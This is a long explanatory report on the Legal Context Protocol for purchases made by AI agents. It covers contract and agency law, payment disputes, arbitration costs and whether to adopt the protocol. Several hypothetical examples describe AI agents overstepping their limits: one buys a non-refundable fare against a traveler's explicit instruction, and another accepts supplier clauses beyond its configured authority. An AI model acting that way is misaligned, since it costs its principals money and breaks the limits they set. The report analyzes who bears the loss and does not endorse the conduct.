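- The mistake concerned a basic assumption behind the contract.
- It had a material effect that harmed the person who made it.
- That person did not bear the risk of the mistake.
- The other side knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable (extremely one-sided or unjust).

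The traveler can probably show that a refund was a basic assumption and that losing it was costly. It is harder to show that the traveler did not bear the risk, because a court may well decide that someone who sends an unsupervised agent to buy a ticket accepts the chance that it will choose badly. The last condition is the main obstacle, because the airline had no reason to know that anything was wrong and a non-refundable fare is too common to be unconscionable.

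Article 8 of UNCITRAL's model law has a similar effect. A seller can't rely on an automated action if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the buyer did not expect it. The parties can agree otherwise, so a seller may try to remove this protection through its terms.

The traveler's best protection is therefore to make sure the airline receives the limit before it accepts payment. An instruction that stays in the buyer's software proves what the traveler wanted, but doesn't prove that the airline knew about it. LCP has no message for sending the limit to the airline. The agent could include the limit in its order, or in an AP2 mandate once that protocol supports one for refunds.

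It also helps to tell the traveler about the fare immediately. A US Department of Transportation rule requires airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours or to let the customer cancel within that time without penalty, if the flight is at least a week away. A confirmation with "non-refundable" in the first line might prompt the traveler to cancel in time, saving $1,400 and avoiding a lawsuit.

### Keeping what the agent bought

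Waiting two weeks creates another problem, because a principal can ratify an unauthorized purchase by accepting it afterwards. If the traveler reads the confirmation and keeps the ticket until the trip falls through, the airline will argue that the traveler approved the fare.

In a larger example from McCormack and Hoffman, a manufacturer's purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers over a weekend. Because of a configuration error, it accepts a clause that makes the manufacturer cover claims against the suppliers. On Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. McCormack says in the American Arbitration Association's podcast that by the time anyone notices, ratification is "already complete on most of those deals".

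The company may not have ratified the purchase. A principal normally has to know the material facts to ratify, and the staff knew that goods had arrived, not that the agent had exceeded its authority. However, a company that knows it hasn't checked and goes ahead anyway may bear the risk. Hoffman warns that willful blindness may undermine a defense of ignorance.

With LCP records, the manufacturer would have a copy of every supplier's terms in its own files, so it would be harder to claim that it didn't know them. A company that keeps these records but never searches them may therefore be worse off than one that has none. But the manufacturer could also group the 12,000 purchases by hash. If the suppliers use standard documents, it might have only a few hundred different texts to search for the clause, and it could object before it accepts the goods.

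### Who bears the payment loss

The traveler might also ask the bank to reverse the payment, but this will probably fail under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, the law presumes that a transfer is authorized if the consumer gave an agent payment credentials, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. Official commentary on the Act's implementing regulation treats a family member or co-worker who exceeds a consumer's instructions the same way. The consumer is liable until they tell the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Someone who stops using an agent should therefore notify the bank as well as change the agent's settings.

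Customers have a little more room to dispute credit card charges. A charge is authorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. But the customer can also dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The traveler would say that the agreed ticket was refundable. The airline could use an LCP record to show that the fare it delivered matched the terms the agent accepted.

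That record doesn't prove the traveler authorized the purchase. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a merchant may have to show proper authorization and authentication to defeat a chargeback, in which the card issuer takes the payment back. A merchant that keeps only the terms and their hash would not have that evidence.

Companies that pay by wire have less protection. Goodwin explains that a company and its bank can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the company generally has to honor the payment even if nobody authorized it.

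The traveler could instead make a claim against the company that provides the agent. Goodwin considers this the least settled area, because payment law doesn't allocate losses between a user and an agent provider. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connection with only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags, for a user who gave no instruction about connection times. The traveler who asked for a refundable ticket has an easier case, because the agent broke an explicit instruction. LCP doesn't record that instruction, so the traveler should save the conversation.

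The provider may still have disclaimed responsibility in its own terms. Hoppe (2026), in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, observes that agents can move money without becoming legally responsible for what they do. If the airline is entitled to its money and the provider's disclaimer is valid, the traveler bears the loss.

### When the retailer's terms settle the question

PYMNTS reports that retailers such as Target already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own. These retailers are trying to avoid arguments about authority. If a customer accepted a term to that effect when opening an account, it should help the retailer, because the customer has told the retailer directly that it may rely on the agent. That is much the same as giving the agent apparent authority. Under UNCITRAL's Article 7, the term might also count as an agreed procedure for attributing the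 agent's actions.

The argument is circular if the principal never accepted the terms. Suppose an agent uses guest checkout at a store its principal has never visited. The store can't prove that the agent had authority to accept the store's terms by pointing to a clause that only the agent accepted. Apparent authority has to come from something the principal did, such as supplying the payment card.

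Such a clause doesn't cancel every protection either. Parties can't contract out of UETA's error rule, and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't let consumers waive their rights in advance. The clause only helps establish whose purchase it was, so a court can still refuse to enforce an unfair term in that purchase.

### Does a better record favor the seller?

Consumers have some reason to be wary of LCP, because it can make a seller's terms easier to prove without improving them. A customer might once have benefited from a seller's poor records. Under LCP, the seller may be able to show the exact text and when the customer's agent accepted it, even though no person read it.

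Asking a person to approve the purchase is only a partial answer. Stanford Law School notes that users often accept complex terms without reviewing them carefully.

*Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy* discusses a framework by Robin Kar and Xiaowei Yu, who call certain non-cooperative terms unenforceable "pseudo-contract". On that view, even perfect proof of such a clause wouldn't make it part of the bargain.

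Courts have usually been less generous to customers. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), a couple bought cruise tickets through a travel agent in Washington State. The tickets, which arrived after they had paid, required them to bring any lawsuit in Florida. One of them was injured on board, and the US Supreme Court enforced the clause. The Legal Context Protocol's legal appendix cites the case to support clauses that choose a court. But the couple had effectively conceded that they had notice of the clause, so the case doesn't settle whether notice to an agent is enough.

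FBT Gibbons thinks customers who use agents may have a stronger argument that the contracting process was unfair. Sellers usually answer complaints about standard terms by saying the customer could have read them, but that answer is weaker if the customer never saw the checkout. Courts may still be reluctant to throw the terms out, because an agent's acceptance doesn't make the terms themselves any more one-sided.

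A seller could answer that the customer chose an agent that can read every clause in seconds. That argument is reasonable against a company with lawyers and a detailed buyer policy, but less convincing against a consumer who installed a shopping app and doesn't know whether it checks for arbitration clauses.

The record can also help customers. The Legal Context Protocol's legal appendix says that without a hash, the side with better records has the advantage, and that side is usually the larger company. A customer who can prove that the old terms allowed a 30-day refund can stop the seller from relying on a newer version. The record helps only if the customer has evidence the seller can't easily dispute, such as a signed receipt.

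Hoffman worries that a simple defense of "my agent did it, not me" would encourage companies to use agents more aggressively and disclaim whatever went wrong. Holding principals to their agents' purchases gives them a reason to supervise. This argument is strongest when applied to businesses that choose and configure their own agents, and courts could accept it for those businesses without being as strict with consumers.

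The record can also help customers challenge an illegal term. McCormack and Hoffman's paper describes agents that accept warranty disclaimers that breach US consumer law, and the penalties could apply to each sale. If the seller's receipts all carry the same hash, a regulator can use them to show that the seller included the same illegal clause in thousands of purchases. An individual customer may still struggle to use this evidence if the terms require each customer to arbitrate separately.

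Better evidence is worth having, but a court should treat a matching hash as proof of the text and decide separately whether the customer agreed to it. Goodwin advises merchants to show clear terms, including refund policies, before the agent completes the purchase. If an airline sells a $1,400 non-refundable ticket, telling the traveler so in a short message would be fairer than keeping a perfect record of a clause the traveler never saw, and it would give the airline better evidence of consent.

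In 2026, it was still unclear how courts would treat these purchases. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* advises companies to plan for legal uncertainty because existing state AI laws are not aimed at payments by agents. In July, Consumer Finance Monitor reported Hoffman's observation that courts have historically adapted old doctrines to new technology case by case, but left open whether that would be enough for agents or whether legislatures would have to act.

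## Using the record when a purchase goes wrong

In the dataset example from Four Pillars, the buyer could prove that it had paid but little else. Suppose instead that both companies used the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) at Level 4. A Korean company's agent pays an Indian supplier $8,000 for 10,000 image files. Under the terms, the supplier guarantees that every file will open and gives the buyer 30 days to claim a refund. Four days after delivery, an engineer finds that 5,000 of the files won't open, and the buyer wants $4,000 back.

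### What each side should have kept

The Legal Context Protocol's worked example lists six items of evidence after a Level 4 purchase.

| Item | What it shows in this dispute | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Terms document | The promise about the files, the refund period and any limit on liability | The other side's copy will do if its hash matches. If nobody has a copy, the hash can't recreate one. |
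| Snapshot of the discovery file | The dispute arrangements and contacts that the supplier listed that day | The company relies on the dispute clause in the terms, which probably carries more weight anyway. |
| Signed acceptance | That the company's key accepted this text for this order | A payment that carries the hash is the next best evidence. The supplier usually needs this item more than the buyer does. |
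| Supplier's receipt | That the supplier confirmed the same hash, if the supplier signed it | The company falls back on the payment record, or on a proposal that the supplier may dispute. |
| Buyer policy | The limits that the company set for its agent | Little changes, because nobody disputes the agent's authority here. |
| Address of the dispute service (`api`) | Where software can look up the agreement or file a claim | The company writes to the supplier or files with the dispute provider directly. |

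Both companies should keep the whole record except the buyer policy, which only the buyer should keep. The buyer has no reason to show it to the supplier unless the agent's authority is questioned.

Suppose the supplier now produces a copy of the terms that allows only 48 hours for refunds. If only the company's copy matches the hash on the signed receipt, the 30-day period applies. If neither copy matches, someone's software may have altered the file while saving it, and both sides should look for an unaltered copy in a backup or an email. An arbitrator can still weigh a copy that doesn't match, as with any other disputed document, but the hash won't help show whether it is genuine.

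Comparing the wording first can make an argument about hashes unnecessary. If both copies contain the same promise about the files and the same refund period, it doesn't matter much which one is authentic.

### Proving that the files are corrupt

The project describes the buyer's evidence at Level 4 as complete, but none of the six items shows what the supplier delivered. The supplier can accept all the terms and still say that the files were fine when they left its server.

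A signed list of the hashes of all 10,000 files would fill most of this gap. If a downloaded file matches the supplier's list and still won't open, the supplier sent a bad file. If the file doesn't match, the damage happened during the download or afterwards, and the company should download it again before complaining. LCP doesn't require such a list, so the buyer has to ask for one.

Without a list, the company should keep an untouched copy of the delivery, the download log and the results of a test that tries to open each file. It should run that test as soon as the files arrive, because after four days the supplier can suggest that the company damaged them. The company also needs the product description, since standard terms may not mention image files.

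Stone (2026), in *ADRP*, bases a draft dispute protocol on this gap between proving an action and proving its quality. Software can settle a dispute over a broken signature or an expired authorization from the records alone. A dispute over quality needs an arbitrator or acceptance tests that the parties agreed on beforehand. For the dataset, "every file opens in this program" would be a good test, though it wouldn't detect images with the wrong labels.

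### Where to take the complaint

The company should start with the returns address in the discovery file. Its agent can send the order number and a list of the bad files there, and an honest supplier may well refund the money. If the supplier refuses, someone at the company writes to the dispute contact. In the project's examples, this address belongs to the seller, so writing to it gives notice of the claim but doesn't start a case with an outside body.

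The `method` field names the rules for the next stage, in this case the Commercial Arbitration Rules of the American Arbitration Association (AAA). In arbitration, the two sides agree to let a neutral person decide their dispute privately instead of going to court. The decision, called an award, is usually binding. A court can enforce it but will rarely reconsider the dispute itself.

To start arbitration, the claimant submits a demand, the filing fee and the contract's arbitration clause, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA Expedited/Fast Track Roadmap*. The clause should therefore be in the terms document. If only the discovery file names the AAA, the supplier may argue that it never agreed to arbitrate there. When a contract doesn't mention the AAA, the AAA asks the other side to agree to arbitration. If the other side doesn't agree, the AAA closes the case and keeps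 $525 of the filing fee in a US case, or $750 in an international one.

The `jurisdiction` field may not answer the question Four Pillars' buyer had, which was whether Indian or Korean law applied. An entry such as "New York, USA" could mean the law that governs the contract, the legal home of the arbitration, or the courts that can hear a case. The terms should state each of these separately.

The Legal Context Protocol project calls the arbitration clause verifiable because anyone can check its text against the `clauseId` hash. A match shows only that the downloaded clause is the one the discovery file identifies. The hash would still match if the supplier's terms contained a modified version requiring three arbitrators. The AAA's international fees for three arbitrators start at $9,000 for a case that reaches a hearing, which is more than the dataset cost. The simplest protection is to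 put the full clause in the terms document, where `atrHash` covers it too.

Before a purchase, an agent could use the dispute provider's `catalog` to generate a clause requiring one arbitrator and a decision based on documents. The catalog is much less useful after something goes wrong, because the supplier has to agree to any change and may prefer a process too expensive for the buyer.

### What arbitration would cost

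The American Arbitration Association's *Commercial Arbitration Fee Schedule* (2025) covers domestic business disputes. Cross-border cases such as this one fall under the *International Arbitration and Mediation Fee Schedule* (2026) of the association's international division, the International Centre for Dispute Resolution (ICDR). Under both, the claimant pays a filing fee, plus a final fee if the case goes to a hearing. The table assumes one arbitrator and excludes their pay.

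| Loss | US case: filing fee | US case: total with hearing | International case: filing fee | International case: total with hearing | Total as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $950 | $1,775 | $1,450 | $2,600 | 44 to 65 times the loss |
| $4,000 | $950 | $1,775 | $1,450 | $2,600 | 44% to 65% |
| $185,000 | $2,975 | $5,250 | $3,675 | $7,000 | 2.8% to 3.8% |

#### A $4,000 loss

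Arbitration is barely worthwhile for the dataset buyer. If the arbitrator decides on documents alone and charges $2,000, which the two sides split, the buyer pays $2,450 including the filing fee. With an 80% chance of winning the full $4,000, it would recover $3,200 on average, leaving $750 before any staff or legal costs. The buyer would keep more if the arbitrator ordered the supplier to cover the arbitration costs, as the fee schedules allow, but it can't count on that.

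The AAA also offers a cheaper process in which an AI system drafts the award and a human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite the draft before signing it. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant pays a flat $2,500, which includes the arbitrator's fee. Both sides submit their arguments and evidence in writing, then check the AI system's summaries of them. With no extensions or counterclaim, the deadlines add up to about nine weeks, plus the time for checking the summaries.

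This process suits a dispute that rests on documents and test results. But $2,500 is more than 60% of the company's claim, and the ordinary international process would cost the company more than that only if the arbitrator charged it over $1,050 on top of the filing fee. The supplier also has to agree to the AI process. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the $2,500, and a case with an existing AAA clause moves to the ordinary rules. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports cost savings of at least 35% from early tests of the AI system, but that figure comes from the AAA.

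The two sides could also try mediation, in which a mediator helps them reach a settlement but can't impose one. Each side pays $350 plus its share of the mediator's charges, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Commercial Mediation Procedures and Costs* (2026). Mediation could work if the supplier accepts that some files are bad and disputes only how many.

#### A $40 loss

A single $40 loss is not worth arbitrating, but a company with 500 such losses with the same supplier may be able to combine them into one $20,000 claim. The international filing fee for that claim is about 7% of the amount. The hashes on the receipts would help the company find the purchases made under the same terms.

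Consumers have a different fee schedule, the American Arbitration Association's *Consumer Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures Administrative Fee Schedule* (2026), which caps their filing fee at $225, still more than five times a $40 loss. But the business owes $375 once the consumer has filed properly and another $1,400 when the AAA presents an arbitrator, who then charges the business $300 an hour. A sensible seller would refund the $40 long before the case reached an arbitrator. The case can also move to a small-claims court before the AAA appoints an arbitrator, and the consumer then gets the filing fee back.

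#### A $185,000 loss

Arbitration makes much more sense for the hospital network with the $185,000 MRI scanner. If the scanner never works, $7,000 in fees is a small part of the claim. Even if the arbitrator's pay brings the total to $30,000, that is about 16% of the loss. Lawyers and technical experts could easily cost more than the arbitration.

### Cheaper ways to get the money back

The best remedy for corrupt files is usually to check them before the supplier gets paid. A program can try to open each file and release the payment only if they all open. This costs almost nothing per purchase, so it works for a $40 order as well as an $8,000 one, provided the payment system can wait for the result.

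If the supplier insists on payment first, the buyer can start with a small order. Here, 100 files at 80 cents each would have cost the company $80. It would probably have found about 50 bad files and lost $40 instead of $4,000. It could then have added the supplier to its agents' list of refused sellers, which would have been a better use of its time than a formal complaint over $40.

A chargeback is worth trying if the company paid by card. Asking for one usually costs the buyer nothing, and the terms and the file tests are useful evidence. But US consumer-credit protections generally don't cover business purchases, so the company depends mostly on its card agreement and the card network's rules. The card issuer's decision doesn't finally settle the contract dispute, and the supplier could still bring a claim for its $4,000. If the agent paid in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied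 in value to a currency such as the dollar, there is no card issuer to reverse the payment.

Escrow is better for the MRI scanner. A third party could hold the $185,000 until the hospital has installed the machine and run an agreed set of tests. Escrow could work for the dataset too, if the fee is low and the money is held long enough. In Stone's draft, the example settings release payment to the seller after 72 hours if the buyer doesn't object. The engineer found the bad files on the fourth day, after the supplier would have been paid. Escrow also needs a rule for who settles disputes, so a large contract may need both escrow and an arbitration clause.

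The likely outcome of the dataset dispute depends on the signed list of file hashes. With the list, the company can show the supplier that 5,000 files match the signed hashes and don't open. The supplier's best move is then to refund the $4,000, since it could lose the same amount in arbitration and pay the costs as well. Without the list, both sides have an arguable case, and the company might reasonably settle for $2,000.

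### The AAA's two roles

The AAA helps run a standard that directs buyers and sellers to dispute providers, and it is a dispute provider itself. The full example in an earlier version of the Legal Context Protocol's schema named the AAA's commercial rules and linked both the clause and the catalog to adr.org, the AAA's website.

The May 2026 draft (v1.4) is more neutral. Its page on Level 4 uses the placeholder "Dispute Resolution Service Rules" and leaves the provider's web address blank. In the worked example, the seller still names the AAA, but the buyer also accepts the rules of JAMS and the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC). A seller can name any other provider or leave out the dispute fields entirely, because the terms address is the only field the protocol requires.

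The examples still matter because busy sellers copy them. A seller that pastes in the worked example and changes only the company name will have chosen the AAA without thinking about it. Integra Ledger's software, which many sellers may treat as the default, also offers AAA-backed dispute resolution, according to the Legal Context Protocol. The project could reduce the AAA's advantage by rotating the providers in its examples.

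Sellers have good reason to compare providers' prices. The NAM, a US competitor of the AAA, charges 20% less than the AAA for domestic claims of both $4,000 and $185,000, not counting the arbitrator's pay (*Comprehensive Fee Schedule*, 2026). Other providers can cost more. The filing fee alone under the ICC's *Highly Expedited Arbitration Provisions* is $5,000, more than the dataset buyer lost.

A subtler conflict of interest could arise if one side argues that an LCP record is unreliable, because an arbitrator from the AAA's roster would then be judging a standard that the AAA promotes. The AAA doesn't decide the case, and its arbitrators must be impartial and disclose any financial interest in the outcome. These safeguards are reasonable for most disputes, but a party that expects to challenge the standard itself might still prefer an arbitration provider that isn't involved with it.

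### Protocols for the dispute itself

LCP mostly covers the period before a dispute. In the project's first draft, from March 2026, Agent Legal Context's *Dispute Resolution* set out a full process, from filing and evidence to a ruling and an appeal, that could attach to a blockchain record. The May draft replaced that process with links to outside services.

The Agentic Dispute Protocol (ADP) (Kotecha, 2025) starts roughly where LCP stops. It defines the messages that agents and a dispute service exchange to file a claim, answer it, submit evidence and receive an award. The service can use arbitration, mediation or expert determination, in which a specialist decides a technical question. Each award comes as a PDF for people and a JSON file for software.

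| | LCP (May 2026 draft) | ADP (October 2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Publish and identify the terms before a purchase | Exchange claims, evidence and awards afterwards |
| Evidence | Terms, acceptance and receipt | Also covers system logs, messages, financial records and expert reports |
| Protection against changes | Hash of the terms document | Hash, timestamp and signature for each piece of evidence, plus a linked log of every step |
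| Who decides | Whichever provider the terms name, if any | People, AI systems or a mixed panel, depending on the agreed method |

LCP and ADP could work together. The dataset buyer would submit the LCP terms as a contract and its file tests as system logs. The dispute service would record each submission with the hash of the previous entry, so nobody could change an earlier one undetected. This protects the evidence only after the buyer submits it, so if the company had already damaged the files itself, ADP would preserve the damaged versions.

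ADP is not well established. Kotecha submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as an individual draft, which expired on April 17, 2026. The draft presents a service from Kotecha's own company, Consulate, as its first working deployment. In the first version of ADRP, Stone's company, SwarmSync, chooses the arbitrators. Kotecha and Stone therefore have a commercial interest in a dispute standard, as the AAA does.

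Kotecha's draft lets an agent file a claim itself. Stone's lets the agent only warn its principal, who decides whether to file and pay a fee of 10% of the purchase price, up to $1,000. Stone's approach seems better when filing costs money, because an agent that automatically sent every complaint to the ICDR could spend $1,450 trying to recover $40. But Stone's first version covers only disputes between US businesses, so the dataset buyer couldn't use it.

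As of early December 2026, no publicly known decision had relied on an LCP record. Four Pillars wrote in June that the AAA and the other contributors still had to prove the protocol's legal force in an actual case. An unpublished decision may already exist, since arbitration is usually private and the AAA keeps awards under its AI-led rules confidential. ADP's award format has a field for marking an award as public, which would let other buyers and sellers learn from the result. The first useful precedent for LCP may have to come from a court or from two parties willing to publish their award.

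## Deciding whether to adopt the standard

Anyone can check whether a website supports the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) by requesting one small file from it. But more than five months after the June 2026 launch, there is no widely known count of the domains that serve this file or public list of the shopping agents that look for it. A company deciding whether to adopt LCP has to rely on a list of supporters, some integration guides and the history of similar files.

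### Supporters and users

LCP launched with 17 founding contributors in addition to its two stewards, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and Integra Ledger. The AAA groups them into five enterprise and payments companies (Google, IBM, Circle, UiPath and Wayfair), seven blockchain organizations, and five providers of identity services and other infrastructure.

Fifteen of the 17, all but Google and IBM, supplied a statement for the launch announcement that Cejvan reposted. The statements are supportive, but none of the companies says in them that it has published a discovery file or runs an agent that reads one. Wayfair, the only big retailer in the group, is "proud to support" LCP. UiPath, which sells automation software, looks forward to "exploring its application" in regulated industries. The storage company Pinata has a more concrete role, but as a supplier to the project, not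 as a shop that sells under LCP. Integra Ledger's reference software uses Pinata to preserve copies of terms.

Official support from the payment protocols is also hard to find. Several have general-purpose fields that can hold the hash of the terms, so a seller can send it without anyone's permission. But in the May 2026 draft, the Legal Context Protocol project was still inviting the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) working group to register the hash field as an official extension. Legal Context Protocol's *A2A Integration* contains the same invitation to the stewards of Agent2Agent, a protocol Google created for passing tasks between agents. The project concedes there that custom entries work only if the receiving agent recognizes them.

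LCP's guides predate the launch, so some payment protocols may have added support since. A seller should check each protocol's own documentation, because the guides only show where the hash would fit.

In June, Four Pillars found a schema and example files for each level in LCP's code repository, but nobody seems to have published an account of later changes. Developers should read the change history before writing software for LCP, since the hash field's name changed during the spring.

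### The missing companies

OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase, which between them helped create ACP, the Machine Payments Protocol and x402, were not on the founding list. Four Pillars warns that these companies could build a legal layer into their own protocols and leave LCP without a role. The stewards seem aware that such companies are missing, because their invitation to join the coalition lists developers of commerce and payment protocols first.

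A company missing from the founding list hasn't necessarily refused to use LCP. The protocol is free, so OpenAI could have its shopping agents look for the file at any time without joining anything. The decision to adopt depends on whether agents request the file, since a seller gains almost nothing from publishing it if no customer's software reads it.

Google is therefore the most valuable name on the list. It develops commerce and payment protocols and has AI products that many consumers already use. If its shopping agents looked for the file and preferred sellers that had one, many sellers would publish one within weeks. But Google has not publicly committed to doing this.

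The blockchain organizations have a different reason to take part. According to Four Pillars, most of them are trying to win over banks and large companies, which want to know that a blockchain transaction leads to an agreement a court can enforce. Some also have products to offer. Mysten Labs develops a storage network and an encryption tool that suit LCP's higher levels, and Baselayer offers an identity service in its launch statement.

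Many of the contributors would benefit from Levels 2 to 4, where customers may want storage, signatures or proof of identity, but few would gain much from a one-line file at Level 1. A small seller will probably be offered extra services, most of which it won't need.

### Who will control the standard

The stewards have promised to transfer LCP to a neutral foundation, ideally the Linux Foundation, but their launch material gives no date or conditions. No public sign of a completed transfer had appeared by early December 2026.

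In the meantime, the Apache 2.0 license offers some protection because it lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the specification. Adopters could keep it going if both stewards lost interest. The license doesn't give them a vote on the next version, and although they could publish a rival one, having two incompatible versions of such a small file format wouldn't help anyone.

Bridget McCormack, the AAA's chief executive, who co-wrote both white papers behind the project, left the AAA on October 2. The American Arbitration Association (2026) announced her departure on September 9 and appointed Steve Errick, its chief development officer, as interim chief executive while the board looks for a successor. Errick previously held senior posts at the legal research companies Fastcase and LexisNexis, according to LawNext's *Bridget McCormack, the Former Jurist Who Led Innovation* (2026). McCormack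 went to Clio, a legal software company, to lead its business with courts, according to Legal Futures' *Clio recruits former Chief Justice Bridget Mary McCormack* (2026).

J. Michael Kirkland, the chair of the AAA's board, promised that the association's strategy would continue "without interruption" and said its technology roadmap was unchanged. LCP doesn't appear in the announcement. The departure probably matters more for recruiting new members than for the software, which Integra Ledger maintains. A company that is counting on the AAA's involvement should ask who at the association is now responsible for LCP.

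The AAA also faces a proposed class action in Arizona that accuses it of monopolizing consumer arbitration. In November it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the consumers want to hold it liable for contracts it never entered into, according to Law360's *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly Suit Tossed*. The reported claim concerns arbitration services, not LCP, and may well fail. Still, it strengthens the argument for a quick transfer, because some of the AAA's competitors will hesitate to support a standard that the AAA helps control.

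### Is there really nothing else?

The project overstates the gap when it claims that every agent commerce protocol leaves terms, disputes and enforceability to "someone else" who "does not exist today". Even in March 2026, ACP's checkout linked to the seller's terms, and Kotecha's dispute protocol had been public since October 2025.

The Legal Context Protocol project counts twenty-odd protocols, but its comparison table covers only seven. The table gives Visa's and Mastercard's agent protocols no credit for dispute resolution, although customers who pay by card can often ask for a chargeback. Chargebacks come from the card networks' rules, not the agent protocols, but a successful one still returns the customer's money.

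The table's criteria are looser for LCP than for the other protocols. It marks LCP "yes" for escrow and for the identity of the parties, although LCP only links to escrow services and its discovery file has no field for the seller's identity. If the same criteria applied to every protocol, either LCP would lose those marks or the card protocols would gain one for chargebacks.

The narrower claim, that none of the other seven protocols fixes the exact text of the terms and attaches it to a payment, is more defensible. Whether a company needs a protocol that does both depends on what the alternatives already record for it.

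| Approach | Whose terms it carries | What it records | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms link in ACP or Google's UCP | The seller's | The address of the terms | The text behind the link can change |
| OpenAPI, a common format for describing an online service to other software | The service provider's | The address of the terms, next to the technical description | No hash and no connection to a payment |
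| Machine-readable business terms | The service provider's | Values such as the price per call or a monthly quota | No proof that a buyer accepted them |
| MyTerms (IEEE 7012) | The individual's | A privacy agreement that both sides accept | Doesn't cover prices, refunds or delivery |
| AP2 mandate | The user's spending limits | What the user allowed the agent to buy | Doesn't carry the seller's terms |
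| Framework agreement | Terms that both companies negotiate | A signed contract that covers later orders | Useful only if the companies already know each other |
| LCP at Level 2 | The seller's | The hash of the terms for a particular sale | No standard way to send the buyer's own conditions |

MyTerms reverses the usual roles by having a person choose a standard privacy agreement and offer it to a website. If the website accepts, both sides keep a record. Because the standard covers personal data, the vacation buyer couldn't use it to insist on a refundable fare. But a similar standard for purchases would fix the buyer's main problem, which was that the airline never learned about the limit.

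Machine-readable business terms would let a buyer find the refund period without relying on a language model. LCP lets a seller publish such terms as a JSON file but doesn't standardize the labels, so one seller may write `refund_days` and another `returnWindow`.

A company that buys from the same twenty suppliers every month may not need any of these protocols. It can sign a framework agreement with each supplier that covers every later order, including orders its agents place. The agreement can name the agents, limit how much each may spend, and set the refund rules and the governing law. People at both companies will have agreed to it, which avoids most arguments about notice and authority. LCP is more useful for first purchases from a supplier, where negotiating a contract would cost more than the goods.

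Work on competing standards for agents' disputes is at an early stage. W3C's Agentic Arbitration Protocol Community Group had five participants in April 2026, all from one organization. ACP is a more serious threat to LCP, because its developers could add a hash next to the existing terms link with one extra field. If they did, a seller that had already adopted LCP would lose little, because it could keep the same terms file and hash and send them in ACP's format.

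### A cheap file and a weak incentive

The stewards compare LCP's discovery file to robots.txt, which lists the pages on a website that search engines and other automated visitors should avoid. The comparison is encouraging because Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found a robots.txt file with at least one instruction on 94% of 12 million sites, even though visitors are free to ignore it.

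Four Pillars suggests a less encouraging precedent, security.txt, a file that tells researchers where to report a security flaw. It sits in the same ".well-known" folder as LCP's file and is about as easy to write. URIports' *Follow-Up on Security.txt Adoption* (2025) found that only 1.25% of the top million domains had one three years after it became a formal specification.

A newer file, llms.txt, gives language models a guide to a website's content. PPC Land's *llms.txt adoption rises 8.8x but 97% of files get zero AI requests* (2026) reports on an Originality.ai study that tracked more than 3 million sites.

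| File | Adoption | Who benefits, and when |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | 94% of 12 million sites (July 2025) | The site owner, whenever a search engine follows it |
| security.txt | 0.7% of the top million domains (April 2024), then 1.25% (2025) | The site owner, if someone finds a flaw |
| llms.txt | 4,088 sites (June 2025), then 36,120 (May 2026), about 1.2% of those tracked | Nobody much, if AI systems don't read it |

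The percentages come from different samples, but the gap between 94% and about 1% is too large for that to matter. Search engines have looked for robots.txt since the 1990s, and common publishing systems create it automatically, so many site owners have one without thinking about it. LCP has neither advantage yet. If a large e-commerce platform generated the discovery file for every shop it hosts, adoption could jump without any shop owner making a decision.

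The number of llms.txt files grew almost ninefold in a year while AI systems mostly ignored them, which suggests that counting files would be a poor way to judge LCP's success. A seller can get better evidence by publishing the LCP file and checking its server logs after three months. If only search engines and the seller's own staff have visited the file, customers' agents are not reading the terms there.

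LCP is similar to robots.txt in cost, but the incentive to adopt it is more like that for security.txt, because the seller does the work now and benefits only if a customer later disputes which terms applied. Suppose the weather company spends $840 a year keeping its terms file and hash correct (14 hours at $60 an hour). If one sale in 10,000 leads to such a dispute, and the record saves the company $200 each time, it needs 42,000 sales a year to break even. If it sells $25,000 contracts, one in 100 leads to a dispute, and the record saves $5,000 in legal fees each time, it needs 17 sales a year.

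These numbers are invented, and they assume that every customer's agent checks and records the hash. If only one agent in ten does, the weather company needs 420,000 small sales. Level 1 costs much less but also saves less. Its file takes five minutes to publish, but if the company forgets to update it, an outdated refund promise could cost more than that time was worth.

The project expects outside events to push companies toward LCP. It cites the GENIUS Act, a US law on stablecoins that takes effect around January 2027, and predicts that every transaction settled on a blockchain "will need legal context". But the Act mainly regulates stablecoin issuers and doesn't require shops to publish their terms for agents. The project also mentions the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer by the end of 2026. These could help show who authorized a purchase, but they give sellers no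 particular reason to publish a hash.

Large customers could do more to spread LCP. If a company with 500 suppliers asked each for a hash of its terms, most would probably comply, because the request is easy to meet and they would want to keep the customer. Four Pillars thinks adoption will depend instead on whether the big commerce protocols and agent makers turn LCP on by default. A published ruling would also help, but more slowly, because sellers respond faster to lost sales than to legal precedents.

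### What to do now

A seller whose terms already exist as a standalone file should publish the Level 1 file. The work takes minutes, and the seller can remove the file later if nobody uses it. Level 2 is worth adding if the seller can update the hash automatically whenever the terms change. A seller whose terms exist only as a web page can reasonably wait until a customer asks for the file or the seller sees agents requesting it in its logs.

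A business buyer should prefer sellers that publish a hash, and have its agent save whatever terms it finds at other sellers. It shouldn't refuse every seller without the file, because if adoption reached the level of security.txt, an agent that compared ten randomly chosen sellers would have only about a 12% chance of finding at least one that qualified.

The buyer can get most of the benefit without LCP by writing the hash of a supplier's terms on the purchase order and asking for a signed confirmation. The supplier needs no new software for this.

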